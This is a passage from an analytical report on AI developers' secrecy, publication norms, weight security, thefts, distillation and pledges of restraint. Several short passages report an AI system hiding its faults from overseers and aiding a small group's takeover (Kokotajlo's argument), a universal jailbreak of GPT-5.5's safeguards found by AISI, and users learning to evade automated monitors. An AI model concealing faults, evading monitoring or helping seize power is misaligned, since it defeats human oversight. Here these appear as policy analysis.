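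The more precise figures come from the developers, who have an interest in looking advanced. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects several. Anthropic's researchers estimated that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which the paper describes as probably overstated. In another Anthropic assessment, the same model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI models for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure measures how much OpenAI uses AI and is weak evidence of how much more research gets done.

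If the fourfold gain is accurate, 100 defectors could do the work of 400 people, which is close to the number credited for GPT-5. Ten could do the work of 40, still far short of a frontier team. The true gain is probably smaller, because extra labour helps less when experiments have to wait for chips. Defectors would also need a model to help them. A developer can cut off access to its own systems, but nobody can take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

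Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect. He says this could make restrictions harder to enforce, because copies of a model are far harder to find than human researchers, especially if the model is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. It could also make them easier to enforce, because closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer moral and legal objections than closely monitoring a person.

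Whatever leverage researchers have would end once AI systems could do their work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI system able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. This is only one forecast, and Clark's company is trying to build such a system. But if he is roughly right and researchers took until 2029 to organise a pledge to withhold their labour, their employers would no longer need it.

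## What silence about advanced AI does and does not show

Researchers who stay in the field can still withhold their results. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that now wants governments to halt superintelligence, decided to keep most of its findings to itself. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first organisation to do so. The headline is the best-documented use of "radio silent" for AI, but the phrase can cover several kinds of silence. A laboratory may stop publishing papers, a company may not have announced a model it already has, or a government may have said nothing about building AGI. Some people take such silence as a sign that somebody has made a decisive discovery, is building something in secret, or has quietly stopped work.

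### MIRI's decision and what came of it

Under the new policy, MIRI kept its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained the reasons in *2018 Update*. One reason was that publishing might be dangerous. MIRI was working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and Soares could not tell in advance whether a better theory of alignment would also help people build more powerful systems.

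He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks how large the error in a calculation could be. It makes the answer more trustworthy but no faster to compute, so insights of that kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't identify a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. If MIRI's insights were more like probability theory, publishing them might speed up the technology MIRI feared.

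Most of the other reasons had little to do with danger. MIRI's researchers were in a hurry, explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders would get much from such ideas. Researchers also said they thought more freely in closed meetings, because they could decide later whether an idea was safe to share. Soares expected the policy to speed up research overall, though he admitted that recruiting staff, attracting donors and getting useful criticism would be harder.

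Readers raised further costs in the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which linked to the announcement. One thought the policy made sense for an organisation concerned only with research progress, but was a very bad way to build a field. Another pointed out that future researchers learn by reading MIRI's existing work. A third, who was planning a dissertation in a related area, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had. A reader who supported the policy said that biosecurity researchers have the same difficulty, because publicly discussing how to prevent an attack can give someone the idea for one.

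In December 2020 Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the secret research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. An outsider who had taken MIRI's silence as a sign of a breakthrough would have been mistaken, though this doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that, for some lines of research, nobody outside really knows what MIRI tried or why it did or didn't work.

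MIRI's silence was also poor evidence of danger, because MIRI worried about results that few others would have thought risky. Soares quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who recalled how anxiously MIRI had checked that an earlier piece of theory, with no practical engineering in it, was safe to release.

By 2024 MIRI had almost reversed its approach. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that MIRI's top priority was now public communication and policy change. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments could agree to hold back frontier AI for a very long time. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is one product of this change.

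Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's experiment would be useful because it would generate data about the consequences of secrecy. It generated little, because MIRI was one small organisation that had never trained a frontier model, and nobody can say how its research would have gone if it had been done openly.

### How developers came to publish less

A publication norm is a shared expectation about which research results people publish, delay or withhold. In 2018 the norm in AI was to post a paper online immediately, before other scientists reviewed it. OpenAI had already warned in its charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

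In February 2019, OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates had built and released a copy of about the same size with roughly $50,000 worth of computing. The delay gave people several months to study the smaller versions, but OpenAI could not have kept models like GPT-2 out of circulation for much longer.

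In March 2023, OpenAI let the public use GPT-4 but left the model's size, training data, computing power and training method out of the technical report. The report gives both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, told The Verge that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition.

Google DeepMind had a stronger tradition of publishing. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times article in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists were cited as saying that the company had made it harder to publish research. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes part of the article. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper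 was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing "the transformer papers" today. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google's competitors went on to use it.

Newer companies may never have published much research in the first place. John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues searched for papers and preprints with a first or corresponding author from any of the 317 AI start-ups that had reached a valuation above $1 billion between 1998 and 2025. More than half of the companies had none, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper. OpenAI received nearly 40% of all the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers.

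These figures exaggerate the silence because they leave out the blog posts and technical reports in which AI companies now announce much of their work. Some announcements are even less formal. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) describes how a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to a long-standing conjecture in July 2026. He announced it in a tweet, which anyone who followed only the journals would have missed.

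Direct assessments of what developers disclose provide better evidence of declining openness. Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026) relays a finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that the most advanced models are now the least transparent, and that developers disclose little about how they trained them. The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100. Its average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. The index changed its criteria and its list of companies between editions, so some of the fall may not reflect a change in developers' behaviour.

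### What a system card leaves out

Developers usually publish a system card or model card when they release a frontier model. The card describes the model's abilities, the tests for dangerous uses and the safeguards against them. It rarely gives the number of weights, the amount of compute, the data mixture or the details of the training method.

Model cards can also be late or lack detail. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without one. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported concerns that the company was prioritizing a fast release over transparency. Google published a six-page card three weeks after the public release. That August, British lawmakers complained that the card lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations" and that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had taken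 part in testing. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) adds that Google DeepMind defended its conduct.

What a card omits matters more than how long it is. A rival could use the training method to build a similar model, so withholding it makes copying harder. The name of an outside evaluator, or a summary of what it found, would help a rival very little, but the public needs that information to judge the risk. A developer that kept quiet only for safety's sake would therefore withhold the recipe and publish most of the test results. (It might have to leave some of them out, such as the exact steps by which a model helped with a biological weapon.)

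Outside evaluators can fill some of the gaps, but developers may limit what those evaluators reveal. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they were worried about trade secrets. The worry is reasonable, since an evaluator inside a company may learn things that a competitor would pay for. But if the company decides what counts as a trade secret, readers can't tell whether an evaluator kept quiet about a training method or a failed safety test.

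### Commercial motives and safety motives

Withholding information can serve both safety and profit. OpenAI's decision not to publish GPT-4's training method made the model harder for both terrorists and Google to copy. Public statements don't settle which motive a developer has, because a company protecting its profits also has good reason to mention safety. The motive is easier to judge from what the developer withholds, who still receives it, and what the developer gives up by withholding it.

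By that standard, DeepMind's reported restrictions look mainly commercial. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays researchers' claims that the company held back work showing that Google's models performed poorly and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Evidence that Google's models perform poorly would hardly help anyone build a dangerous system. Safety can be a reason to keep a weakness secret until the model's owner has fixed it, but that would justify telling OpenAI first and publishing later.

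Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 looks more like caution. The model could find serious security flaws in software. Anews reports that Anthropic gave access to a small group of organisations, so that defenders could prepare, instead of selling it to the public. Anthropic gave up sales, and the people who got access were those best placed to reduce the danger. But Anthropic may also have benefited, because a model with few users is harder to imitate and news of a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity.

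In the same month, OpenAI instead released a version of GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities, to everyone and relied on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users. AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the most capable model in the world on individual cybersecurity tasks and could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) described it as about as capable as Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, if slightly worse.

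AISI found a universal jailbreak, a way around those safeguards that works for any request, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version. Anthropic's restraint kept Mythos from the public, but within weeks a comparable ability was available to anyone who could get past OpenAI's safeguards.

### The gap between having a capability and announcing it

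Anthropic withheld Mythos but spoke about it publicly. There can be a delay between a company developing a capability and the public hearing of it, and another before anyone outside the company may use it. People who estimate how far secret AI is ahead of public AI often treat these two delays as one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, guesses that a frontier capability typically exists for about three to nine months before a company announces it. He offers no data for this figure, which appears in the project's 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. ChinaTalk's allowance for internal use, mentioned earlier, was two months. Public comparisons can mislead if delays vary across companies as much as Kokotajlo's range suggests. Two developers whose announced models are level would be six months apart if one announces after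 three months and the other after nine.

The dated cases of 2026 give only lower limits on the gap between when a capability exists and when it is announced. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested an early version of Mythos in March, and Anthropic announced the model in April. The gap was therefore at least a matter of weeks, but the capability may have existed for longer. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI had also used that model for a claim it made in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI has not said when the model first became able to do such work, so outsiders cannot calculate the gap. Mathematicians can still learn a good deal about the unreleased model's ability, because they can check its proofs without having access to it.

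A government can also delay a release. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6 because of concern about cyberattacks, according to press reports summarised in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. The model's existence was publicly known, though most people could not use it.

Kokotajlo expects the gap to grow as AI approaches AGI, which he defines as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. In his view, leaders would fear a public backlash, a faster race and government intervention, and they could use the system internally to make better ones. The cases of 2026 seem to be evidence against this, since Anthropic and OpenAI both advertised abilities they weren't selling. Companies that need investors have strong reasons to boast. But these are only the cases that became public, so they would not include a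 capability that a company had successfully hidden.

One reader of Kokotajlo's essay doubted that secrecy would hide much even if it succeeded. Everyone already knows what today's models lack, such as better memory and the ability to work on a task for longer, so outsiders could guess what a company with a secret lead had improved. They would still not know how the company had done it or whether the result was safe.

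### Does official silence point to a secret project?

No government has disclosed a secret project to build AGI. This is very weak evidence either way, because a government would say nothing whether or not it had one.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a secret state project exists, and that such a project would stay unannounced 99% of the time. Out of 10,000 possible worlds that fit what they know, 500 have a project, and 495 of those have no announcement. The 9,500 worlds without a project have no announcement either. A project therefore exists in 495 of the 9,995 worlds without an announcement, so the silence lowers the probability only from 5% to about 4.95%.

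Disappearing researchers would be much better evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that top researchers would visibly vanish from public life if there were a project, and a 5% chance that they would if there were none. They then vanish in 250 of the 500 worlds with a project and 475 of the 9,500 without, so an outsider who notices their absence should raise the probability of a project from 5% to about 34%. If they are all still around, it falls to about 3%.

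| What an outsider observes | Chance of this with a project | Chance without one | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 99% | 100% | 4.95% |
| Top researchers vanish | 50% | 5% | 34% |
| Nobody vanishes | 50% | 95% | 3% |
| Researchers stop publishing, when many companies restrict papers | 50% | 40% | 6% |
| Nobody vanishes, when a project could use existing companies | 90% | 95% | 4.7% |

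The evidence weakens easily, as the last two rows show. Flyorov's inference from missing papers worked because physicists had published regularly before the war. AI companies now have ordinary commercial reasons for holding papers back, so a well-known researcher who stops publishing probably just works under stricter publication rules. And if a government worked through a company that already employs the right people, nobody would have to disappear.

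So far the leading researchers have been easy to find. More than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Transformer notes that people announce new jobs at AI companies on social media so often that it has become a running joke. This is evidence against a secret project that has removed many leading researchers from public life. It is much weaker evidence against a small project, or one staffed by people who were never well known.

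Politicians' apparent ignorance is weak evidence too. Members of Congress who ask naive questions about AI may not know about a secret project. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, yet Harry Truman learned what it was for only when he became president in 1945.

Silence is equally poor evidence that somebody has secretly suppressed AGI. Today's fast progress is strong evidence against suppression, because a government or company that had stopped the field would presumably have stopped its progress too. Suppose, again for illustration, that there were a 10% chance of seeing progress this fast under secret suppression and a 90% chance without it. An initial 5% belief in suppression would then fall to about 0.6%. When the White House held up GPT-5.6, several news outlets soon reported it, and one quoted a memo by OpenAI's chief executive. One leak doesn't show that every such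 order leaks, but it is a reason to doubt that officials could secretly restrain many companies for years.

A government could more plausibly keep a single insight secret, as GCHQ did for a few years with public-key cryptography. Observers can't rule out a similar secret in AI, but they have no reason to infer one from silence.

### Why secret development might be dangerous in itself

Kokotajlo argues that secrecy would make the development of AGI more dangerous, not safer as some people hope. One of his two reasons is that very few people would check the work. He imagines a few dozen people inside a company deciding whether its most powerful system is trustworthy, while executives and a handful of officials decide which warnings to take seriously. The White House might want outside experts but hesitate to admit them, because each one could leak information.

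Some faults in an AI system are easy to correct once people notice them. Having few checkers matters most for faults that the system itself tries to stop people from noticing or correcting. Kokotajlo thinks a single fault of this kind could be catastrophic when the system is more capable than its makers and has access to much of their work. He thinks openness could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the search for such faults.

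That number is a guess, and many of the extra people would look at the same easy things. Experts also keep joining AI developers. Transformer describes economists, philosophers and a former White House adviser doing so in the first half of 2026. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in comparable fields. If developers hire many of the people who could check their work from outside, openness will bring fewer independent critics than Kokotajlo hopes.

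His other reason is that even if the system works as intended, the small group that controls it could use it to take over the government. Kokotajlo thinks well-meaning leaders might be tempted too. For example, they might fear prosecution for reckless decisions they made while developing the system, and ask it how to avoid being prosecuted.

Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad because it would intensify the race. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. Under his proposal, once a model reached a certain score on agreed tests, its developer would have to publish the best results of its internal systems. The developer would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally. It would publish a safety case, a reasoned argument that its systems are not endangering the public,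 and let its employees criticise it openly. He does not want developers to publish their weights.

Misuse is the most obvious worry, since one of the 10,000 might want help with a biological weapon. In a discussion of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, commenters suggested limiting how much each researcher could use a model, screening requests automatically and having people read roughly one in a thousand conversations. Random reading alone would not be enough. Someone who held 100 harmful conversations would have about a 10% chance of having at least one read, and after 1,000 the chance would be about 63%. The commenters also proposed using AI to help with these checks. This could work much better if the AI flagged suspicious conversations, but a clever user might learn to avoid being flagged.

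A different objection in the same discussion was that disclosure could help other developers catch up. Internal test results show which research directions work and attract investment to them, and access to a model lets rivals imitate it. Another commenter replied that a rule for every company would work differently from one company's voluntary disclosure, and asked whether developers spend more on safety when their rivals are further behind. Nobody in the discussion had evidence on this. One participant suggested that information should ideally pass from the most reckless companies to the more careful ones, which a rule applying equally to everyone would not ensure.

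One commenter thought that Kokotajlo overestimated how much openness would affect who holds power. Whoever sets the goals of a superintelligent system holds the power, whether or not the public is watching, and there is no reliable way to combine the wishes of everyone on Earth into a set of goals. Openness would not settle who should set those goals, but it might still prevent a secret takeover, because officials and citizens would at least know that there was something to resist.

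Theft is the hardest worry to assess. Every outside researcher with access is another person a spy could recruit, and an announcement tells foreign intelligence services which company to target. Kokotajlo replies that the Chinese government would probably find out anyway, much as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did, and that a safety case would not help it race faster. This reply depends on foreign spies succeeding. If they do, secrecy mostly keeps information from the public and from scientists who might have found a mistake, but if developers can protect their secrets, disclosure would give foreign governments new information.

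## How well AI developers keep their secrets

Daniel Kokotajlo's case for openness assumes that foreign spies would learn a developer's secrets anyway. How likely that is depends on what the developer wants to protect. A finished model's weights, the algorithmic insights behind it and the knowledge that something is possible reach outsiders in different ways, and outsiders need different things to use each.

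| What the developer wants to keep | How others get it | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Theft, or a leak by someone with authorised access | Chips to run the model |
| Algorithmic insights | Staff who change employer, conversation, stolen documents, independent discovery | Chips, data and staff to train a model |
| The knowledge that something is possible | Announcements, products on sale, a rival's own success | A working method, and everything needed to train a model |

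Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the whole cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief could run a model like these for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). But weights fill terabytes, so the developer can watch for the large transfer needed to copy them, and most staff can use a model without being able to read its weights. The model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, is harder to keep secret because an engineer can memorise it and many more people need to know it.

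An outsider who can't get a model's weights can still distil the model by training another one on its answers. The new model is usually weaker, but much cheaper to make than one trained from scratch.

Algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, list 44 ways to obtain them without permission. The experts they consulted thought that routes through people and careless procedures were highly feasible even for the least capable adversaries. Employees sometimes reveal insights by accident, in casual conversation or a conference talk. The losses can be large. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, so a rival that obtains an insight worth another halving gains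 about eight months of progress at the field's average rate. The rival may also find the same insight independently.

A developer cannot sell a new ability without revealing that it is possible, and this alone can save a rival time. Suppose a rival has three promising approaches, each takes six months to test, and only one works. Testing them one after another in random order takes 12 months on average. If a product on sale shows which approach works, the rival needs only six.

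### RAND's five security levels

RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff at frontier developers. It then proposed five levels of security for model weights, which have become the usual yardstick. RAND defines each level by the attackers it should withstand, and lists the measures a developer would probably need to reach it.

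| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| 2 | Most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights stored only on servers, regular outside reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Two independent layers of security, strict limits on who can reach the weights |
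| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Four independent layers, isolated storage of weights |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight independent layers, a network completely cut off from the outside |

Levels 4 and 5 differ mainly in how badly a state wants the weights. Level 4 addresses operations that the top states can carry out more than 100 times a year, while level 5 covers the handful they care about most. A developer at level 4 is therefore reasonably safe only while it isn't one of those states' top priorities. If governments believed that a company was close to superintelligence, it could hardly count on being a lower priority.

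Additional security layers help much more if they fail independently. If each layer let through one attempt in ten, two would let through one in 100 and four one in 10,000. But an employee with permission to pass several layers can make them all fail at once. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

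In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. A first version of a detailed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in 2026. RAND's experts largely agreed on the first two benchmarks but disagreed about what the higher levels would achieve. Some thought the measures for level 3 would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the second group is right, secrecy can keep weights from criminals and terrorists but not from a determined great power.

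Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five matching levels for algorithmic insights. The first two require little more than ordinary good practice, and the third adds formal classification of documents and a programme to detect disloyal staff. The top two could require shielded rooms, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These restrictions would be hard to impose on researchers when competitors are offering them huge sums to move. The framework also relies on letting few people see the whole picture, which would leave fewer people able to notice the kind of fault that worries Kokotajlo.

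### What developers have reached

Developers rarely say which of RAND's levels they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI on data centres and model weights, says this is "not publicly stated anywhere". She adds that developers are moving away from keeping weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, but sometimes still do so. Keeping weights on these machines fails to meet even level 2 of RAND's benchmark.

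The closest thing to an official rating is a developer's claim that it has met its own standard. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had put its "ASL-3" security standard into effect. The standard covers attacks by criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees, but not by sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company, which makes it roughly comparable to RAND's level 3. Critics objected that Anthropic runs its models on machines belonging to cloud companies, whose staff might be able to copy the weights. An Anthropic employee replied that, as far as he knew, the company was well protected against people with physical access to those machines, though he had not followed how it checked its partners.

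Other developers' security is no easier to check. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceXAI) claimed in its risk framework that its security could stop a motivated attacker without state backing. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended security at roughly RAND's level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. That was a target for a future model, so it does not show what level Google had achieved.

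In November 2026 Anthropic described new security measures alongside the delay to its next training run. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models. It plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic insights. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and is replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. Anthropic said that no security incident had prompted these measures. Its stock-market prospectus had already mentioned stronger protection against theft of its model weights, according to Tech Trenches.

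The figure of 18,000 doesn't show how many of the issues would have helped a thief, or how many remain. All of the issues existed while Anthropic was training and selling earlier models. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. If so, other developers presumably had thousands of similar problems, and may not have fixed them.

The descriptions of the clusters don't establish a security level either. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) calls them isolated, which is close to RAND's wording for level 4, while "highly restricted" sounds more like level 3. Storage is also only one part of the benchmark. RAND warns that a second, less secure copy of the weights can undo the protection of the first.

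Better security at one company also does little to protect the industry as a whole, because the leading models are so similar that a thief can target the worst-protected developer. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of losing their weights in a given year, the chance that at least one would lose them would be 41% in one year and 79% over three. If one developer cut its own risk to 2%, the yearly chance for the group would fall only from 41% to 36%. The 10% figure is invented, but the pattern holds for any plausible number.

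### Thefts, leaks and lawsuits

The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal account, more than 500 by prosecutors' first count and more than 1,000 by a later one. The files described Google's specialised chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. This knowledge of how to build the machines that train a model is closer to an algorithmic insight than to a set of weights.

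While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a November 2023 company document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". During one of Ding's trips to China, an intern used Ding's identification card to make it look like he was in the office. According to the indictment, Google searched his network activity only after learning in late December 2023 that he had presented himself in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. By then, about 19 months had passed since the first upload.

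In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). But in August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not prove that, when Ding took the files, he knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government.

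The theft counts stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months too lenient for such a "systematic and brazen" theft. Ding's lawyers, who had argued at trial that information open to thousands of Google employees could not be a trade secret, asked for three months of home confinement. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reports that the American government imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities linked to him. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

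In this case, one trusted employee took a large amount of valuable information from a leading developer and was not caught for more than a year. The case does not show that the information helped anyone build a competitive model. The punishment may be too light to deter someone who expects to make a fortune from a start-up.

Developers have accused one another too. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company was hiring its staff to obtain its secrets. OpenAI denied this and called the suit part of a campaign of harassment by Musk. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because it made allegations about several departing employees but didn't plausibly show that OpenAI itself had acquired or used the secrets. The judge allowed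 xAI to submit a new version and didn't decide whether the employees had taken anything. The ruling illustrates how hard it is to separate theft from ordinary hiring, since a new employer benefits from what people remember as well as from what they copy.

The known leaks of weights also came from people with authorised access. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models.

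These cases are probably a poor guide to how often theft happens, because some thefts are more likely to be discovered than others. Outsiders learned of the leaked weights because the people who had them posted them publicly. Ding's theft was discovered after he advertised his company. A spy who copies weights for a government would want to keep the theft secret, and the developer may not notice it because it still has its own copy.

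A developer that notices a theft may not tell the public. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it. Any estimate of the total number of thefts therefore depends on what share become public, which is unknown. Five known cases would imply about ten in all if half become public, or about 100 if one in 20 do.

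### Copying a model through its outputs

Developers have more reason to publicise distillation, because complaining about it may win them government help. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was copying its models' outputs.

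The three companies did not immediately answer journalists' questions about Anthropic's accusation. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier version of the charge in 2025, in material accompanying a paper in *Nature*. The company said it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained text that OpenAI's models had written. When the American government made similar accusations in April 2026, China's embassy in Washington called them groundless.

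Outsiders can't settle the dispute because they can't see the accusers' account records or the accused companies' training data. Even if Anthropic's count is right, it doesn't show how much the copying helped. By that count, MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for only about 150,000, or less than 1% of the total. So few exchanges probably don't explain most of what DeepSeek's models can do, though carefully chosen examples can be far more useful than random ones.

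In a position paper on open-weight models, Anthropic argues that distillation can bring Chinese models "to within a few months of the US frontier", but cannot make them equal to American ones. It calls for a crackdown on distillation and strict export controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both, so the claim deserves some caution. The claim is at least compatible with the rough estimate, cited by ChinaTalk, that distillation closes about half of a 13-month gap.

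A developer can block suspicious accounts and limit how much each customer can ask, but the answers it sells to customers can still be used to train other models. It could avoid this problem almost entirely by not selling access to its model, but its investors might not accept the lost revenue.

### How long the lead lasts

Incidents show that secrets get out, but the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a better measure of how much difference the losses make. This lag is the time between the release of a leading closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. Epoch AI has put the average at roughly three to four months for general capability, and Britain's AI Security Institute has put it at four to seven months for cybersecurity tasks. Epoch's figure for Chinese developers is about seven months. The open-weight lag can be shorter because American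 companies have released strong open-weight models too.

The lag between a closed model's release and the arrival of a downloadable equivalent is the longest that secrecy can have kept an ability out of public hands after release. Secrecy probably accounts for only part of that lag, because competitors also need time to train their own versions. If a competitor would need three months to do so from a published recipe, secrecy accounts for at most one month of a four-month lag. Any months of internal use before release are additional to the lag.

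The lag cannot show how the followers caught up. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid most of that reasoning from users. A little over four months later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar scores. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. But OpenAI also told reporters that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. Soon afterwards, in an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei credited DeepSeek with "some important innovations" but argued that its low costs fitted an existing trend. DeepSeek may well have both found the ideas independently and trained on OpenAI's outputs, and the lag would still have been four months if it had done only one of these.

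Better security could lengthen the lag considerably if followers catch up mainly through theft, hiring and distillation, but even perfect security would change little if they catch up mainly through their own research. One could check whether the lag grows after developers tighten their security, as Anthropic is doing now. The result may be unclear, though, because chip supplies and publication rules will be changing at the same time and could also affect the lag.

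The measurements have weaknesses. Open-weight developers may train their models to do well on well-known tests, which makes the lag look shorter than it is in practical work. An average can also hide a long lag in one dangerous skill. And the measured lag depends on whether companies release their weights. If every Chinese developer stopped releasing them, the measured lag would grow even though no secret was better protected, and the Chinese government would still have access to the models.

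The trend is discouraging for a government that wants to use secrecy to gain time for safety work. In the same interview, Amodei imagined the United States being two years ahead of China and using six months of that lead to make its systems safe. By November 2026 he thought American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Using the same share of that lead, a quarter, would give them between six weeks and three months.

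## What AI developers have done when they promised restraint

A developer can use a lead of a few months for safety work only if it is willing to let its rivals catch up. AI developers have been promising some form of restraint since 2023, and what they did after each promise is the most direct evidence of whether they can be relied on to hold back.

### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if developers did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer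 scientist Yoshua Bengio.

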